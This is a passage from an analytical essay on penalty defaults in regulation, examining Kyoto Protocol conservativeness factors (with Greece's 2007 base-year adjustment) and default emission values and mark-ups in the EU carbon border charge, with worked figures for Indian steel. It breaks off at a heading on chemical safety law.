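| Over 10%, up to 30% | 20% | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.0647 |
| Over 30%, up to 50% | 40% | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.1227 |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 75% | 0.82 | 1.21 | 1.2123 |
| Over 100% | 150% | 0.73 | 1.37 | 1.3705 |

For 2008 to 2012, the factor is 1.02 for the carbon content of power-station fuel, which is well known, and 1.37 for nitrous oxide from farm soils, which depends on weather, soil and fertiliser. The factors for carbon that forests and soils remove from the air in those years are below 1, because a government gains by overstating removals.

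The decision explains the factors as the 25th or 75th percentile of a log-normal distribution, meaning one in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the familiar bell curve. It prints no formula, but the one in the last column reproduces the whole table and is easy to derive. Let M be the basic estimate and U the uncertainty assigned to the band, written as a fraction. Suppose that M is the median of the distribution and that M(1 + U) is the upper end of a 95 per cent range. On a bell curve, that upper end lies 1.96 standard deviations above the centre, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

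σ = ln(1 + U) / 1.96

The 75th percentile lies 0.674 standard deviations above the centre. The factor is therefore

e^(0.674σ) = (1 + U)^(0.674/1.96) = (1 + U)^0.344

The 25th percentile is as far below the centre as the 75th is above it on a logarithmic scale, so the base-year factor is the reciprocal of the 75th-percentile factor. For the widest band, 2.5^0.344 is 1.37, and its reciprocal is 0.73. A log-normal distribution is suitable because emissions cannot be negative, whereas a normal distribution with an uncertainty of 150 per cent would imply a fair chance of negative emissions. The same formula works for any estimate with a known uncertainty, including one of training compute.

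### Who gains from the factor

If the IPCC's uncertainties are right, an adjusted estimate set at the 75th percentile is too high three times out of four and too low the rest of the time. Suppose the basic estimate for a source is 100,000 tonnes and the factor is 1.37, so the adjusted estimate is 137,000 tonnes. That is 57,000 tonnes too high for a country that really emits 80,000, but 33,000 too low for one that emits 170,000. If the second country's government knows its true emissions, it gains by leaving the source out of its inventory and waiting for an adjustment.

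A government that knows no more than the reviewers still has a reason to avoid the adjustment. The mean of this distribution is about 112,000 tonnes, which is higher than the median because a few very high values are possible. The factor therefore overstates such a government's emissions by about 25,000 tonnes on average. In the narrowest band, the average overstatement is only about 2 per cent. The penalty is thus heaviest for the sources that are hardest to measure. That is sensible if the aim is to encourage measurement, but an honest government is also most likely to make mistakes with these sources.

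The first of two rules that limit the gain for high emitters is a floor. For a year in 2008 to 2012, an adjustment cannot lower the figure that the government submitted. For the base year the rule is a ceiling, and an adjustment cannot raise the figure. The floor can leave a government that reports honestly but documents badly worse off than one that reports nothing. For example, if a government reports 150,000 tonnes by a faulty method and the adjustment calculation gives 137,000, the 150,000 stands. If the government had left the source blank, there would be no submitted figure to act as a floor, and the reviewers would enter 137,000.

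The second rule lets reviewers depart from the table if they judge the result too conservative or not conservative enough, provided they explain why in their report. The test is deliberately stricter for lowering the figure than for raising it. For any year from 2008 to 2012, reviewers may go above the table if they think true emissions are higher than the adjusted figure, but may go below it only if they think true emissions are much lower. A team that suspects a country of hiding a large source can therefore stop the country from benefiting by not reporting it, but only if the team has some evidence of the source's size.

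The conservativeness factors depend on IPCC uncertainties, so they don't rise as more countries report well. They therefore don't cause the unravelling that a regulator can set off by recalculating the average of the parties that remain silent.

A government can also escape the factor with little effort. For many sources it may apply the tier 1 method itself, using the same standard figures that the reviewers would use, and report M instead of 1.37M without measuring anything new. The cost of proof in the previous section's disclosure condition is then close to zero. Almost every government should comply, but the regulator learns little beyond what it could have calculated from published statistics. An adjustment does more to encourage real measurement where a government believes that its emissions are well below the standard estimate.

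### The Greek base year

UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Greece* (2007) covers an April 2007 review of the data that would determine Greece's assigned amount. Greece had reported base-year emissions of 111.1 million tonnes. Under the EU countries' agreement to share out their joint target, Greece was allowed 125 per cent of its base-year emissions in each of five years, so every tonne in the base year added 6.25 tonnes to its assigned amount.

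The reviewers concluded that Greece had overstated its base-year emissions in several parts of its energy statistics. In June the Greek authorities answered all the objections within the six weeks allowed, but they defended their figures and revised none. The reviewers then made six adjustments, which the table gives in thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Dividing each adjusted figure by its conservativeness factor gives the basic estimate, which shows how much of the cut came from correcting the error and how much from the factor.

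| Source | Greece's figure | Basic estimate | Factor | Adjusted figure | Cut | Share of cut due to the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from lignite in power stations | 35,257 | 35,207 | 0.98 | 34,503 | 754 | 93% |
| Nitrous oxide from fuel in power stations and industry | 2,167 | 182 | 0.73 | 133 | 2,034 | 2% |
| Domestic flights | 1,469 | 724 | 0.82 | 594 | 876 | 15% |
| Ammonia production | 482 | 404 | 0.98 | 395 | 87 | 9% |
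| Wood burned in homes | 298 | 115 | 0.82 | 95 | 203 | 10% |
| Lubricants burned in vehicles | 143 | 32 | 0.94 | 30 | 113 | 2% |
| All six | | | | | 4,067 | 22% |

Adjustment reduced Greece's estimated base-year emissions by 3.7 per cent, to 107.0 million tonnes, and its assigned amount from 694.1 to 668.7 million tonnes. A neutral estimate would have accounted for 78 per cent of that 25.4-million-tonne reduction. The conservative assumptions accounted for the rest, about 5.7 million tonnes.

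Some of the errors were large. Greece had estimated nitrous oxide using emission factors from a European handbook that were roughly 8 to 18 times the IPCC's standard ones, depending on fuel and industry. Its statistics for domestic flights showed 71 per cent more take-offs and landings in 2004 than in 1990, but 16 per cent less fuel use. The reviewers trusted the flight counts and worked back from 2004 to a much lower fuel figure for 1990. The inventory also listed the same quantity of firewood for every year from 1990 to 2004, and this would match the UN's forestry statistics only if a kilogram of dry wood contained almost as much energy as a kilogram of fuel oil.

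The lignite adjustment, by contrast, arose from a rounding error. A study by the Greek power company had put emissions at 122 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule of lignite. The inventory team converted this to carbon, rounded it, converted it back and arrived at 122.173. Correcting the error took 50,000 tonnes off base-year emissions. Because Greece did not correct it in time, the reviewers also applied the factor of 0.98 to all the country's lignite emissions, which removed another 704,000 tonnes. The correction alone would have reduced Greece's assigned amount by about 0.3 million tonnes, whereas the adjustment reduced it by 4.7 million.

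#### Whether to concede or hold out

Suppose a government can either accept the reviewers' basic estimate during the six weeks or defend its original figure R. If it concedes, it loses R − M. If it defends R and fails, it loses R − fM, where f is the base-year factor. Defending the original figure is the better bet when the chance of success exceeds

M(1 − f) / (R − fM)

This is the share in the last column of the table. Greece needed a better than 93 per cent chance of winning to justify arguing about lignite, but only about a one in forty chance for nitrous oxide. The factor does encourage governments to concede, because they would have nothing to lose by holding out if the default were neutral. But it has the most effect where a small error affects a large source, and almost none where most of the original figure was wrong. A government that has inflated a minor source twelvefold has little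 reason to concede, because the factor applies only to what remains after the correction.

Greece did not respond even to the strong incentive on lignite. It may have thought it was right, but it also had little capacity to produce better data, and a default cannot supply that capacity. The National Observatory of Athens had prepared the inventory under a contract that ended in 2007, and the environment ministry was taking over the work. The reviewers asked to meet the officials who would be responsible, but no meeting took place.

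After the reviewers notified Greece of the adjustments, it neither accepted nor rejected them by the deadline. Under the review guidelines, this silence counted as acceptance, and the adjustments became final. This second default rule prevents governments from delaying the procedure by not answering.

### When an adjustment cost a country its right to trade

Large adjustments carried a separate penalty. Under Decision 15/CMP.1, a country became ineligible for the Protocol's trading mechanisms if an adjustment raised its emissions in any single year of the commitment period by more than 7 per cent of the total it had submitted, or if its yearly percentages added up to more than 20. A country also became ineligible if reviewers adjusted the same major source three years in a row and that source made up at least 2 per cent of its emissions, unless the country had asked for help with the problem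 before 2008 and was receiving it.

The conservativeness factor made it easier for a country to exceed the 7 per cent limit. If a country left out a source equal to 5.2 per cent of its submitted total, and the factor was 1.37, the adjustment added 7.1 per cent and the country lost its eligibility. A neutral estimate would have added 5.2 per cent, well under the limit. A country that left out a single source of 7 per cent or more lost its eligibility even without an adjustment.

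For a country that had to buy allowances or credits to meet its target, exclusion from the market could cost far more than the extra tonnes. The penalty also rose abruptly, since a country with an adjustment of 6.9 per cent only had to cover the extra tonnes, while one with an adjustment of 7.1 per cent also lost access to the market.

Greece's adjustment did not count towards these limits because it concerned the base year. Greece still lost its access to trading in 2008 (UNFCCC, *Status of submission and review of the initial reports*, 2008), after reviewers formally questioned whether it could maintain an organisation capable of producing inventories and the Compliance Committee took up the question. The harshest sanction in the best-documented case therefore resulted from institutional weakness rather than wrong figures.

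### Whether the threat improved the inventories

By May 2008, reviewers had visited 37 of the Protocol's parties to check their initial reports and had calculated adjustments in only "a few cases", according to the UNFCCC. Only two of the review reports published by then raised a formal question about compliance, because the other parties had resolved the problems that reviewers found. A successful penalty default should produce this pattern: if the threat of an adjustment works, governments correct their figures within the six weeks allowed and reviewers rarely have to apply one.

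The same record would appear even if the threat of adjustment had no effect. A government may correct an error simply because experts from other countries have pointed it out, or because the correction takes little work. Reviewers also have reasons to accept a mediocre revision, which would likewise leave no adjustment in the record. The UNFCCC secretariat noted that calculating adjustments took a lot of time and made it hard for review teams to meet their deadlines, and that some experts had declined to take part because of the workload in their regular jobs. The member countries had asked for the guidance on adjustments to be applied consistently, which suggests some worry that different teams were treating similar problems differently.

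GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, consulted experts close to the review process. They called the reviews rigorous and said that the feedback helped countries improve their inventories, though they also saw limitations. Their praise concerned the review as a whole, so it provides little evidence of what the factor of 1.37 added.

#### Four thousand working days

Pulles, who has led such reviews, tried to measure both the effort they take and their results. The effort estimates come from a survey of about 200 reviewers and UNFCCC staff, of whom 46 replied. A review with a country visit took about 150 working days, including preparation and writing. A centralised review, in which one team in Bonn examines several countries in the same week, took about 83 days per country. Reviewing some 40 countries a year took roughly 4,000 working days, a quarter of them by UNFCCC staff.

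Pulles examined whether reviews were correcting important errors by following each country's figures for 2008 through the five inventories it submitted from 2010 to 2014. Most changes in the main sectors were smaller than 3 per cent, and there were about as many decreases as increases. National totals typically have an uncertainty of 3 to 8 per cent, and the changes were almost entirely within the ranges that countries had reported. Pulles compares the review process to using a sledgehammer to crack a nut, but still credits it with making inventories more transparent, giving countries confidence in one another's figures and deterring cheating.

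The most relevant finding for a penalty default is that revisions were split evenly between increases and decreases. An adjustment to a 2008 figure can only raise it, so governments that feared adjustments should have corrected underestimates more eagerly than overestimates. Pulles found no sign of this, which is evidence against a strong effect of the default on revisions in those years.

The study does not rule out an earlier effect. The initial reviews took place in 2007, and a government that improved its reporting in response would have submitted a sound figure for 2008 the first time, leaving nothing to revise. A study of later changes would miss this deterrent effect. The study also pools countries that faced adjustments with countries that didn't, and it cannot separate changes that reviewers prompted from those that national statisticians would have made anyway.

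A correction can matter even when it falls within the uncertainty range. The 3.7 per cent cut to Greece's base-year emissions was within the usual range for a national total, but it reduced the country's allowances by 25 million tonnes. Random errors tend to cancel out across sources and countries, but a government that always errs in its own favour gains from every small error. The uncertainty range cannot be used to distinguish random errors from self-serving ones.

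Figures for forests and other land changed far more between inventories. Australia, Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland each reported land as a net source of emissions for 2008 in some inventories and as a net remover of carbon in others. Pulles blames unclear IPCC guidance. The timing of adjustments may also have contributed. If a country chose to account for land use over the whole period, reviewers could adjust those figures only in the final year's review, so the threat of adjustment came late.

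Pulles proposes that reviewers ignore any issue that would change a total by less than a third or a half of its uncertainty, as long as the country has a sound system for producing inventories. Pulles and Hanle (2023), in *fit for purpose approach for reporting and review*, suggest that each review team trust the previous one and concentrate on what has changed. Either idea would save a lot of work, and in a country with a sound system, the first would have prevented an adjustment like the one for Greek lignite. But a government that knew the cut-off would know how far it could misstate its figures without risking an adjustment, and the default would have no effect on smaller errors.

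#### Looking for a comparison

Isolating the effect of the default requires a comparison with countries that went through the same review without the threat of adjustment. The United States and Turkey are approximate examples. Neither had a Kyoto target, but all developed countries send inventories to the UNFCCC, and experts review them under the Convention. Those reviewers identify problems and recommend improvements, but they do not replace the figures.

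Comparing Kyoto parties with countries that had no binding limit, such as the United States, would be misleading, because those countries faced no adjustments but also had no target that made a low figure profitable. If American inventories turned out to be as good as German ones, adjustments might have been useless, or they might have done just enough to offset Germany's stronger motive to understate its emissions. Canada is also a poor comparison, since it went through an initial Kyoto review in 2007 and only later left the group with targets. Developing countries had no inventory reviews at all, as GAO notes.

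The jumps between bands in the table of factors allow a cleaner test. A source with an uncertainty of 50 per cent gets a factor of 1.12, while one with an uncertainty of 51 per cent gets 1.21, a much larger penalty for a source that is about equally hard to measure. If the size of the factor affects what governments do, they should correct problems more readily in sources just above a boundary than in those just below it. There may be too few sources near a boundary to give a clear answer, but the comparison at least holds the country, its target and its reviewers constant.

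### Errors that nobody corrects

Reviewers do not adjust a figure when the error already counts against the country. In the same report that cut six Greek overestimates, UNFCCC noted that Greece seemed to have overstated how much methane it captured from its landfills, and so to have understated its waste emissions for every year from 1990 to 2004, including the base year. Because a low base-year figure hurt Greece, the reviewers only recommended that it use a better value in its next inventory. Greece could have raised the figure itself before its assigned amount became final.

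The resulting figures are biased against the country. The adjustments correct overestimates but not underestimates in the base year, and do the opposite for 2008 to 2012. This is defensible for enforcing a limit, because a country that meets its target on these figures has probably met it in fact. But it makes the figures a poor basis for estimating global emissions. Adding up many estimates that are each set at the 75th percentile gives a total well above the likely one, because independent errors that would normally cancel have all been pushed in the same direction.

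The one-sided check also affects how governments report uncertain figures. Suppose a statistician thinks a source emits between 90,000 and 130,000 tonnes but cannot document a figure in the middle. Reporting 110,000 risks an adjustment to perhaps 133,000, at a factor of 1.21. Reporting 130,000 adds 20,000 tonnes for certain but leaves the reviewers little to add. If the chance of an adjustment is above about 87 per cent, reporting the higher figure gives a lower expected total. At lower odds the government does better to report its best guess, so the rule encourages deliberate overstatement only where documentation is very poor and reviewers are very thorough. In that situation a government can protect itself by reporting a high figure, without learning more about its emissions.

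## Default emission values in the EU carbon border charge

The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes its replacement figures in advance and charges importers on them, whereas Kyoto reviewers calculated a replacement figure only after finding a fault in an inventory. Under the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge since 1 January 2026 on the goods' embedded emissions, the greenhouse gases released in producing them. EU producers already face a carbon price through the Emissions Trading System (ETS), the EU's carbon market. Lawmakers introduced the border charge to keep production from moving to countries where emitting is cheaper.

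An importer needs one certificate for each tonne of embedded emissions, less some deductions. It can calculate the emissions from the plant's own data, once an accredited verifier has checked them. If there are no verified data, it can use a default value that the Commission publishes.

The importer pays the carbon border charge, but a plant abroad holds the emissions data and may not want to share them. The default therefore puts pressure on the plant only through its customers, unlike in the earlier factory examples, where one firm held the data and paid the charge. According to *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), written for the climate think tank Sandbag, importers may ask suppliers for detailed emission reports, or for contract clauses that make the supplier pay if verification fails. A supplier that wants to keep its production data confidential can offer a bank guarantee instead.

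### How the Commission sets the numbers

Between October 2023 and the end of 2025, importers had to report embedded emissions but paid nothing, and each product had a single worldwide default value. Implementing Regulation 2025/2621, adopted in December 2025, replaced these values with defaults for each product and country of origin. Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2025) reproduces the regulation's recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which the Commission gives its reasons.

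The Commission usually starts with its Joint Research Centre's estimate of a country's average emissions per tonne of product. If neither the Centre's data nor the importers' earlier reports are reliable enough, it uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emission intensities. The Commission also raised some of the Centre's estimates to the 90th percentile of the values importers had reported, where that was higher. According to *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*, from the steel distributors' association EUROMETAL, it did this only where it had more than 30 data points for a product from one country and that country supplied over 3 per cent of imports. Some defaults are therefore more conservative than a Kyoto adjustment, which reviewers set at the 75th percentile, even before the Commission adds anything to them.

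The Commission then adds a mark-up to the default values of 10 per cent in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027 and 30 per cent from 2028. It reasons that an importer buying from a plant dirtier than its country's average would otherwise pay too little. It based the mark-up on how far EU plants differ from the EU average because it finds data on individual foreign plants hard to verify.

The stated purpose is therefore to avoid underestimates, and the recitals do not mention forcing anyone to reveal information. Under the recitals, however, importers should be able to use defaults in the first years and rely on actual emissions afterwards. A default that grows more expensive on a published schedule still gives them a reason to make that change.

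Fertilisers have a mark-up of only 1 per cent. European Commission member Stéphane Séjourné said the exception was meant to avoid price increases, S&P Global reported. It is unrelated to data quality, since emissions also vary widely within fertiliser product codes, depending on nitrogen content.

If a producer cannot identify the country where a precursor (a covered material used to make another covered product) was made, the regulation applies the default value for the country with the highest emissions for that material. Otherwise, a producer could avoid a high national default by claiming not to know the precursor's origin.

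### A tonne of Indian steel coil

For each tonne of goods, the importer pays

P × (E − φB)

where P is the certificate price, E the embedded emissions, B an EU benchmark for the product and φ the share of the benchmark that the importer may deduct. EU steelmakers still receive some ETS allowances free, and φB gives importers a matching deduction. The share is 97.5 per cent in 2026 and falls to zero in 2034, as free allowances for EU producers end. Importers can also deduct a carbon price already paid abroad, under rules described in Haas (2026), *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*. The example below assumes that nobody has paid one.

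The base default for Indian hot-rolled flat steel is 4.28 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of steel. The mark-up raises it to 4.71 in 2026, 5.14 in 2027 and 5.56 from 2028, according to *What is the CBAM mark-up on steel default values?*, a guide by the consultancy Greensutra. Certificates cost €75.28 each for imports in the second quarter of 2026 and more for those in the third, according to *CBAM Certificates* by Ireland's environmental regulator, the EPA. Fastmarkets' *Leaked CBAM provisional benchmarks largely in line with market expectations* gives benchmarks for hot-rolled coil of 1.530 tonnes for steel from a blast furnace and 0.288 for steel from an electric furnace that melts scrap.

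Suppose that one Indian plant has a blast furnace and can prove emissions of 2.5 tonnes, and another melts scrap and can prove 0.6.

| Basis of the charge in 2026 | Emissions counted | Deduction | Charge per tonne of steel | Saving over the default | Saving if there were no deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default value | 4.71 t | 1.49 t | €242 | – | – |
| Actual data, blast furnace | 2.50 t | 1.49 t | €76 | €166 | €166 |
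| Actual data, scrap furnace | 0.60 t | 0.28 t | €24 | €218 | €309 |

The final benchmarks are lower than these provisional ones, which raises the charge on both routes. The blast furnace's saving stays the same if the benchmarks for default and actual data fall by the same amount. EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote* put the default charge for Indian coil at about €270. The formula gives a similar figure, €267, when the ETS price is set at €83, which is about where futures were trading at the time of the vote in December 2025.

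The free-allocation deduction doesn't change the blast furnace's saving, because the importer subtracts the same amount either way, but it reduces the scrap furnace's saving by €91. According to McCloskey's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote* (2025), for most countries an importer that uses a default gets the blast-furnace benchmark whatever the real production route. An importer that reports actual data gets the benchmark for the process the plant uses, so a scrap furnace that reports its low emissions gives up a large deduction. If a country's default, including the mark-up, were below about 1.81 tonnes, using it would cost less than reporting this plant's actual emissions, even though those are only a third of that figure. The deduction weakens the incentive to report most for the cleanest plants, though this effect will fade as free allowances end.

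Most of the blast furnace's saving comes from India's high base default. The mark-up accounts for only €32 of the €166 saving in 2026. By 2028, at the same certificate price, it would account for €97 of about €230. For a plant whose emissions equal the base default, the mark-up is the only incentive to report actual emissions.

#### What it costs to prove the figure

In a survey for the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), importers gave widely varying estimates of what complying with CBAM costs them each year. The Commission uses figures of €900, €5,400, €19,900 and €81,900, the highest of which includes legal fees, training and computer systems. These figures cover more than verification, so they probably overstate the extra cost of using actual data. However, they may leave out what the foreign plant pays. At a saving of €166 a tonne, an importer would recover €5,400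 on 33 tonnes of steel, €19,900 on 120 tonnes and €81,900 on about 490 tonnes.

Neder's own estimate for Chinese flat steel is close to the top of that range. Defaults may be cheaper than actual data for exports below 550 tonnes a year in 2026, and below 350 tonnes in 2034. A trader who buys a few truckloads will therefore often use the default even if the steel is low-emission. An importer of 10,000 tonnes of the blast-furnace coil would save €1.66 million by reporting. A plant can also upload its data once for all its EU customers, which spreads the cost of a verifier's visit over its EU sales.

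### What importers did before they had to pay

Importers could use defaults freely for the first three quarters of the transitional period, until the end of June 2024. After that they had to report actual values, though they could still estimate up to 20 per cent of the emissions of complex goods. Importers that showed they had tried and failed to get the data could select "actual values not available". The European Commission's *On the application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) gives the share of imports reported with actual values.

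| Period | Rule on defaults | All imports | Consignments over 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to June 2024 | Unlimited | 8–11% | 25–31% |
| July to December 2024 | Restricted | 46% | 90–93% |
| January to June 2025 | Restricted | 52–53% | 90–93% |

By the third quarter of 2025, 95 per cent of importers that brought in more than 50 tonnes a year were reporting actual emissions.

The large jump in the second half of 2024, exactly when the rule changed, is poor evidence that penalty defaults improve reporting. Importers paid no charge on either kind of figure, so a high default cost them nothing. They reported because the law required it. Large traders could apparently get figures from their suppliers quickly once they had to, so the cost of obtaining data was probably not prohibitive for them.

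The quality of those figures is less certain. No verifier had to check them, so a supplier could send any plausible number. WTO Center's *What are the default values?* explains that importers using estimates within the 20 per cent limit had to select "Actual data" in the registry, so some entries counted as actual were partly defaults. The Commission's preliminary analysis suggests that the share of outliers fell by more than half between late 2023 and mid-2025. This could be because suppliers measured emissions better or because they learned which values looked normal.

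For electricity, by contrast, only about 3 per cent of declarations used actual values. To use them, an importer had to meet five conditions at once, including a direct contract with the generator and proof that no physical congestion had occurred on the network. Default values for electricity reflect only fossil-fuel generation, so they are unfavourable to importers of solar or wind power. If few importers can meet the conditions, an unfavourable default mainly raises the price of clean electricity. The Commission has proposed to relax the conditions and calculate the default differently.

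#### What nobody can know yet

The charge has applied to imports since January 2026, but importers have not yet had to choose between the two routes. Verification of 2026 data starts in 2027, and the Commission will begin selling certificates on 1 February 2027 (Silva (2026), *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). The first annual declarations are due in September 2027. Even for steel made in 2025 and imported early in 2026, the charge will normally be based on the plant's verified emissions for 2026, so the final figure was not available at import.

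In the first six days of 2026, importers declared 1.66 million tonnes of covered goods at customs, 98 per cent of them iron and steel, according to EUROMETAL's *Iron, steel dominate first CBAM imports*. These figures don't show how importers will declare the goods' emissions. As of December 2026, nobody can say what share of this steel will be declared using default values, whether the plants that report are cleaner than the rest, or how many reports verifiers will reject. The mark-up's effect will be even harder to isolate, because the mark-up rises each year while verifiers become easier to find and the free-allocation deduction shrinks.

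Some early evidence suggests that buyers use emission data when they have them. The Commission's report cites a study of Indian steel exporters by Gian Luca Vriz and colleagues, who found that firms with emissions near or below EU averages kept sales steady and raised prices by 2 to 3 per cent, while prices at high-emission firms fell by about 9 per cent. The study covers a period when no charge was payable, so importers may have been preparing for one. It does not separate the effect of the defaults from that of the expected carbon price.

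### Too few verifiers, and defaults with mistakes in them

Exporters object that they may be unable to find an accredited verifier when they want to prove their emissions. The Commission accepts this and gives the shortage of verifiers as one reason for starting with a mark-up of 10 per cent. For the Indian coil, the lower mark-up saves an importer €64 a tonne compared with a mark-up of 30 per cent. But the blast-furnace plant would still lose €166 a tonne if it could not find a verifier, because most of its penalty comes from the base default, which the Commission did not phase in.

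Neder expects the shortage to ease in China. Verifiers already accredited for the EU carbon market will get fast-track approval, and they can entrust work to Chinese firms. Plants were also slow to prepare. By December 2025, a year after the Commission opened its portal for uploading emission data, only 78 foreign operators had registered.

The accuracy of the defaults is also disputed. EUROMETAL's *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch* (2025) reports that traders called the mark-ups "punitive" and pointed to very high values for India and Indonesia. European steelmakers, who compete with these imports, wanted higher defaults. The Commission replied that the Joint Research Centre would improve its doubtful estimates, and that data from the transitional registry would replace those it could not improve.

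In July 2026 the Commission corrected some of the published default values, attributing the errors to transcription mistakes officials made while assembling the tables in a hurry. The correction is reproduced in Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2026). Officials had left out the default for ferro-nickel from New Caledonia, for example, so importers faced the value for "other countries and territories", which was at least as high. The correction applies retroactively, and since nobody had yet filed a declaration, importers should not have overpaid. The errors still matter for the incentive to report actual emissions, because a plant deciding in early 2026 whether to hire a verifier had to compare the cost with a default that might change.

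The Commission must revise all the defaults and mark-ups by December 2027, and it plans to use registry data. If cleaner plants are the ones that report, as the model of silent firms predicts, an average of the reported figures would be too low as a default for the rest. Using the 90th percentile would offset some of this bias, but the Commission would need independent data on the plants that don't report to measure how much.

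### Dirty plants at home, clean plants for export

Any default based on a national average protects plants whose emissions exceed the default. Customers of an Indian plant that emits 5.2 tonnes would save €37 a tonne in 2026 by using the default of 4.71. The saving almost disappears in 2027, and in 2028, when the default is 5.56, reporting actual emissions becomes cheaper, leaving aside the cost of verification. The Commission uses the mark-up to address this problem, and for this plant it eventually works. Customers of a plant that emits 6 tonnes will still use the default in 2028, and cutting the plant's emissions won't lower their bill until it emits less than 5.56 tonnes.

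A producer can make the same choice for individual materials. The rules allow a steel mill to report actual emissions for its own processes and use default values for some of the precursors it buys. A mill that buys slab will prefer the default if its supplier's emissions are higher than the default value.

Using actual data creates the opposite problem, because a country can send its cleanest goods to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Cicala and colleagues modelled this "backfilling" for Brazilian steel. China has plenty of room to do it, since its CBAM-covered exports of flat steel are, by Neder's estimate, 2.5 million tonnes, or 0.8 per cent of its flat steel production. Once fully phased in, the charge on all of China's covered exports would be €1,385 million a year if they had average emissions, but €303 million if China reserved its lowest-carbon products for Europe. Some of those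 products might come from new low-carbon plants, which would be a real gain, but most of the 78 per cent reduction in the charge could come from sending existing goods to different customers.

Sandbag (2025) argued that the EU could prevent this shuffling by using only default values based on national or regional averages. Its example was a cement exporter that sells Europe cement low in clinker, the ingredient responsible for most of the emissions, and keeps its high-clinker cement at home. Using only averages would stop the shuffling, but the EU would lose the plant-level data. No single plant could then lower its bill by measuring or cutting its emissions, and governments would have to negotiate over the averages.

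The European Commission chose to keep actual data but restrict their use. Its *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (December 2025) would let it attach extra conditions to actual data for particular goods and origins where it has evidence of abuse. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position in June 2026. Under that position, importers in high-risk supply chains may have to show that a supplier is not simply sending its lowest-carbon goods to the EU, according to PwC's *Council position on proposed CBAM expansion*. If they cannot, they may have to use the default value. The European Parliament has since adopted its own position, and the final text depends on negotiations between the two.

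Under these conditions, a plant could have to pay the charge based on default values even if its emissions data were accurate. To avoid this, a clean plant would have to provide proof about its sales to other countries, which an EU verifier can hardly check. If that proof is too hard to provide, clean plants would pay the default-based charge and lose their reason to measure their emissions.

### Borrowing a lower figure

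The Commission worries more about importers that assign goods to the wrong plant. In an example from its impact assessment, an importer buys 90 tonnes from a plant that emits 4 tonnes per tonne of product and 10 tonnes from one that emits 1 tonne, then declares the quantities the other way round. Declared embedded emissions fall from 370 tonnes to 130, which would be worth about €18,000 before deductions. The verifier's report would not reveal the false declaration because it covers each plant's emission rate, not where a shipment came from, and customs declarations don't name the plant either.

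Emissions can also differ greatly between goods from a single plant. After the Commission removed outliers, the emissions importers reported for one cement product code ranged from 0.16 to 1.27 tonnes per tonne, and figures from a single plant ranged from 0.37 to 1.05. An importer could bring in a high-emission grade and declare the figure for a cleaner one under the same code. The default for that code during the transitional period was 1.35, higher than any of the reported values. Had a charge been in force, all of these importers would have paid less by reporting their own figures than by using the default, and many could have paid even less by reporting false ones.

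The December proposal would let the Commission divide product codes more finely and demand evidence of where goods were made, such as the certificate a steel mill issues with its products. An importer without that evidence would have to use the default, so a high default would help deter false reports, as under the Kyoto rules.

National defaults also allow what critics call default shopping. A company could ship slabs from a country with a high default to one with a low default and roll them into coil there. If customs rules treat the coil as a product of the second country, an importer using the default would pay on the lower figure. In 2026, the importer would save about €83 per tonne of steel, including the mark-up, for each tonne of emissions by which the two base defaults differ. The detour is profitable if it costs less than the total saving.

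The rule on precursors of unknown origin prevents only the crudest form of default shopping. The December proposal focuses on the misuse of actual data and would not remove the differences between national defaults. The Commission can already act against arrangements that have no sufficient economic justification apart from avoiding the charge, but a rolling mill that employs people and sells coil clearly has such a justification. A single world default would end default shopping, but it would overcharge average plants in clean countries and undercharge those in dirty ones.

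### From single consignments to 50 tonnes a year

CBAM originally exempted consignments worth no more than €150. An importer could escape the charge by splitting an order into consignments below that limit. This was more practical for screws and bolts than for steel coil. The limit was also low enough that the charge covered many firms whose imports accounted for few emissions. A staff document from the European Commission (2025) describes the burden as particularly onerous for occasional importers of small quantities, who had to obtain an authorisation, file a declaration and buy certificates, as other importers did.

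In October 2025 the EU replaced the limit with an exemption of 50 tonnes per importer per calendar year, counting iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers and cement together (Council of the EU, 2025). Ten parcels of 6 tonnes now count as 60 tonnes, so an importer cannot qualify for the exemption by splitting a shipment. The Commission made the change mainly to reduce paperwork, and expected it to exempt about 90 per cent of importers while still covering 99 per cent of embedded emissions. About 200,000 firms imported covered goods in 2024, and the Commission expected some 18,000 to remain within the scheme.

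A firm could still divide its imports among several companies, each with its own 50-tonne limit, much as an AI developer might divide a training run among affiliates. An importer that exceeds the limit owes the charge on everything it brought in that year. At the 2026 default, importing 51 tonnes of Indian coil instead of 50 raises the certificate cost from zero to about €12,400. The amended law treats artificial splitting to stay below the threshold as circumvention, but authorities have to establish that the companies are connected and that the split is artificial.

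## Presumptions of harm in chemical safety law

In chemical regulation, the missing data often concern whether a product is harmful at all. American law traditionally let the maker benefit from that gap, because a company could usually sell a chemical without testing it, and an agency that wanted to restrict it had to prove the risk. *Information Generation and Use Under Proposition 65* (Cranor, 2008) cites a 1984 report in which the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, found no toxicity data for 78 per cent of the 12,860 chemicals produced in the largest volumes. Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, firms also spend money to discredit public research that suggests they cause harm.

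The regulatory penalty defaults that Karkkainen describes can reverse this incentive. To escape the harsh rule, a firm has to disclose what it knows and may have to produce data that nobody has yet. Producing new data matters more here than in *Hadley*, because a shipper already knows what a late delivery would cost, while a chemical company may have to pay for years of animal studies to learn whether its product is safe.

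### The tenfold factor for children

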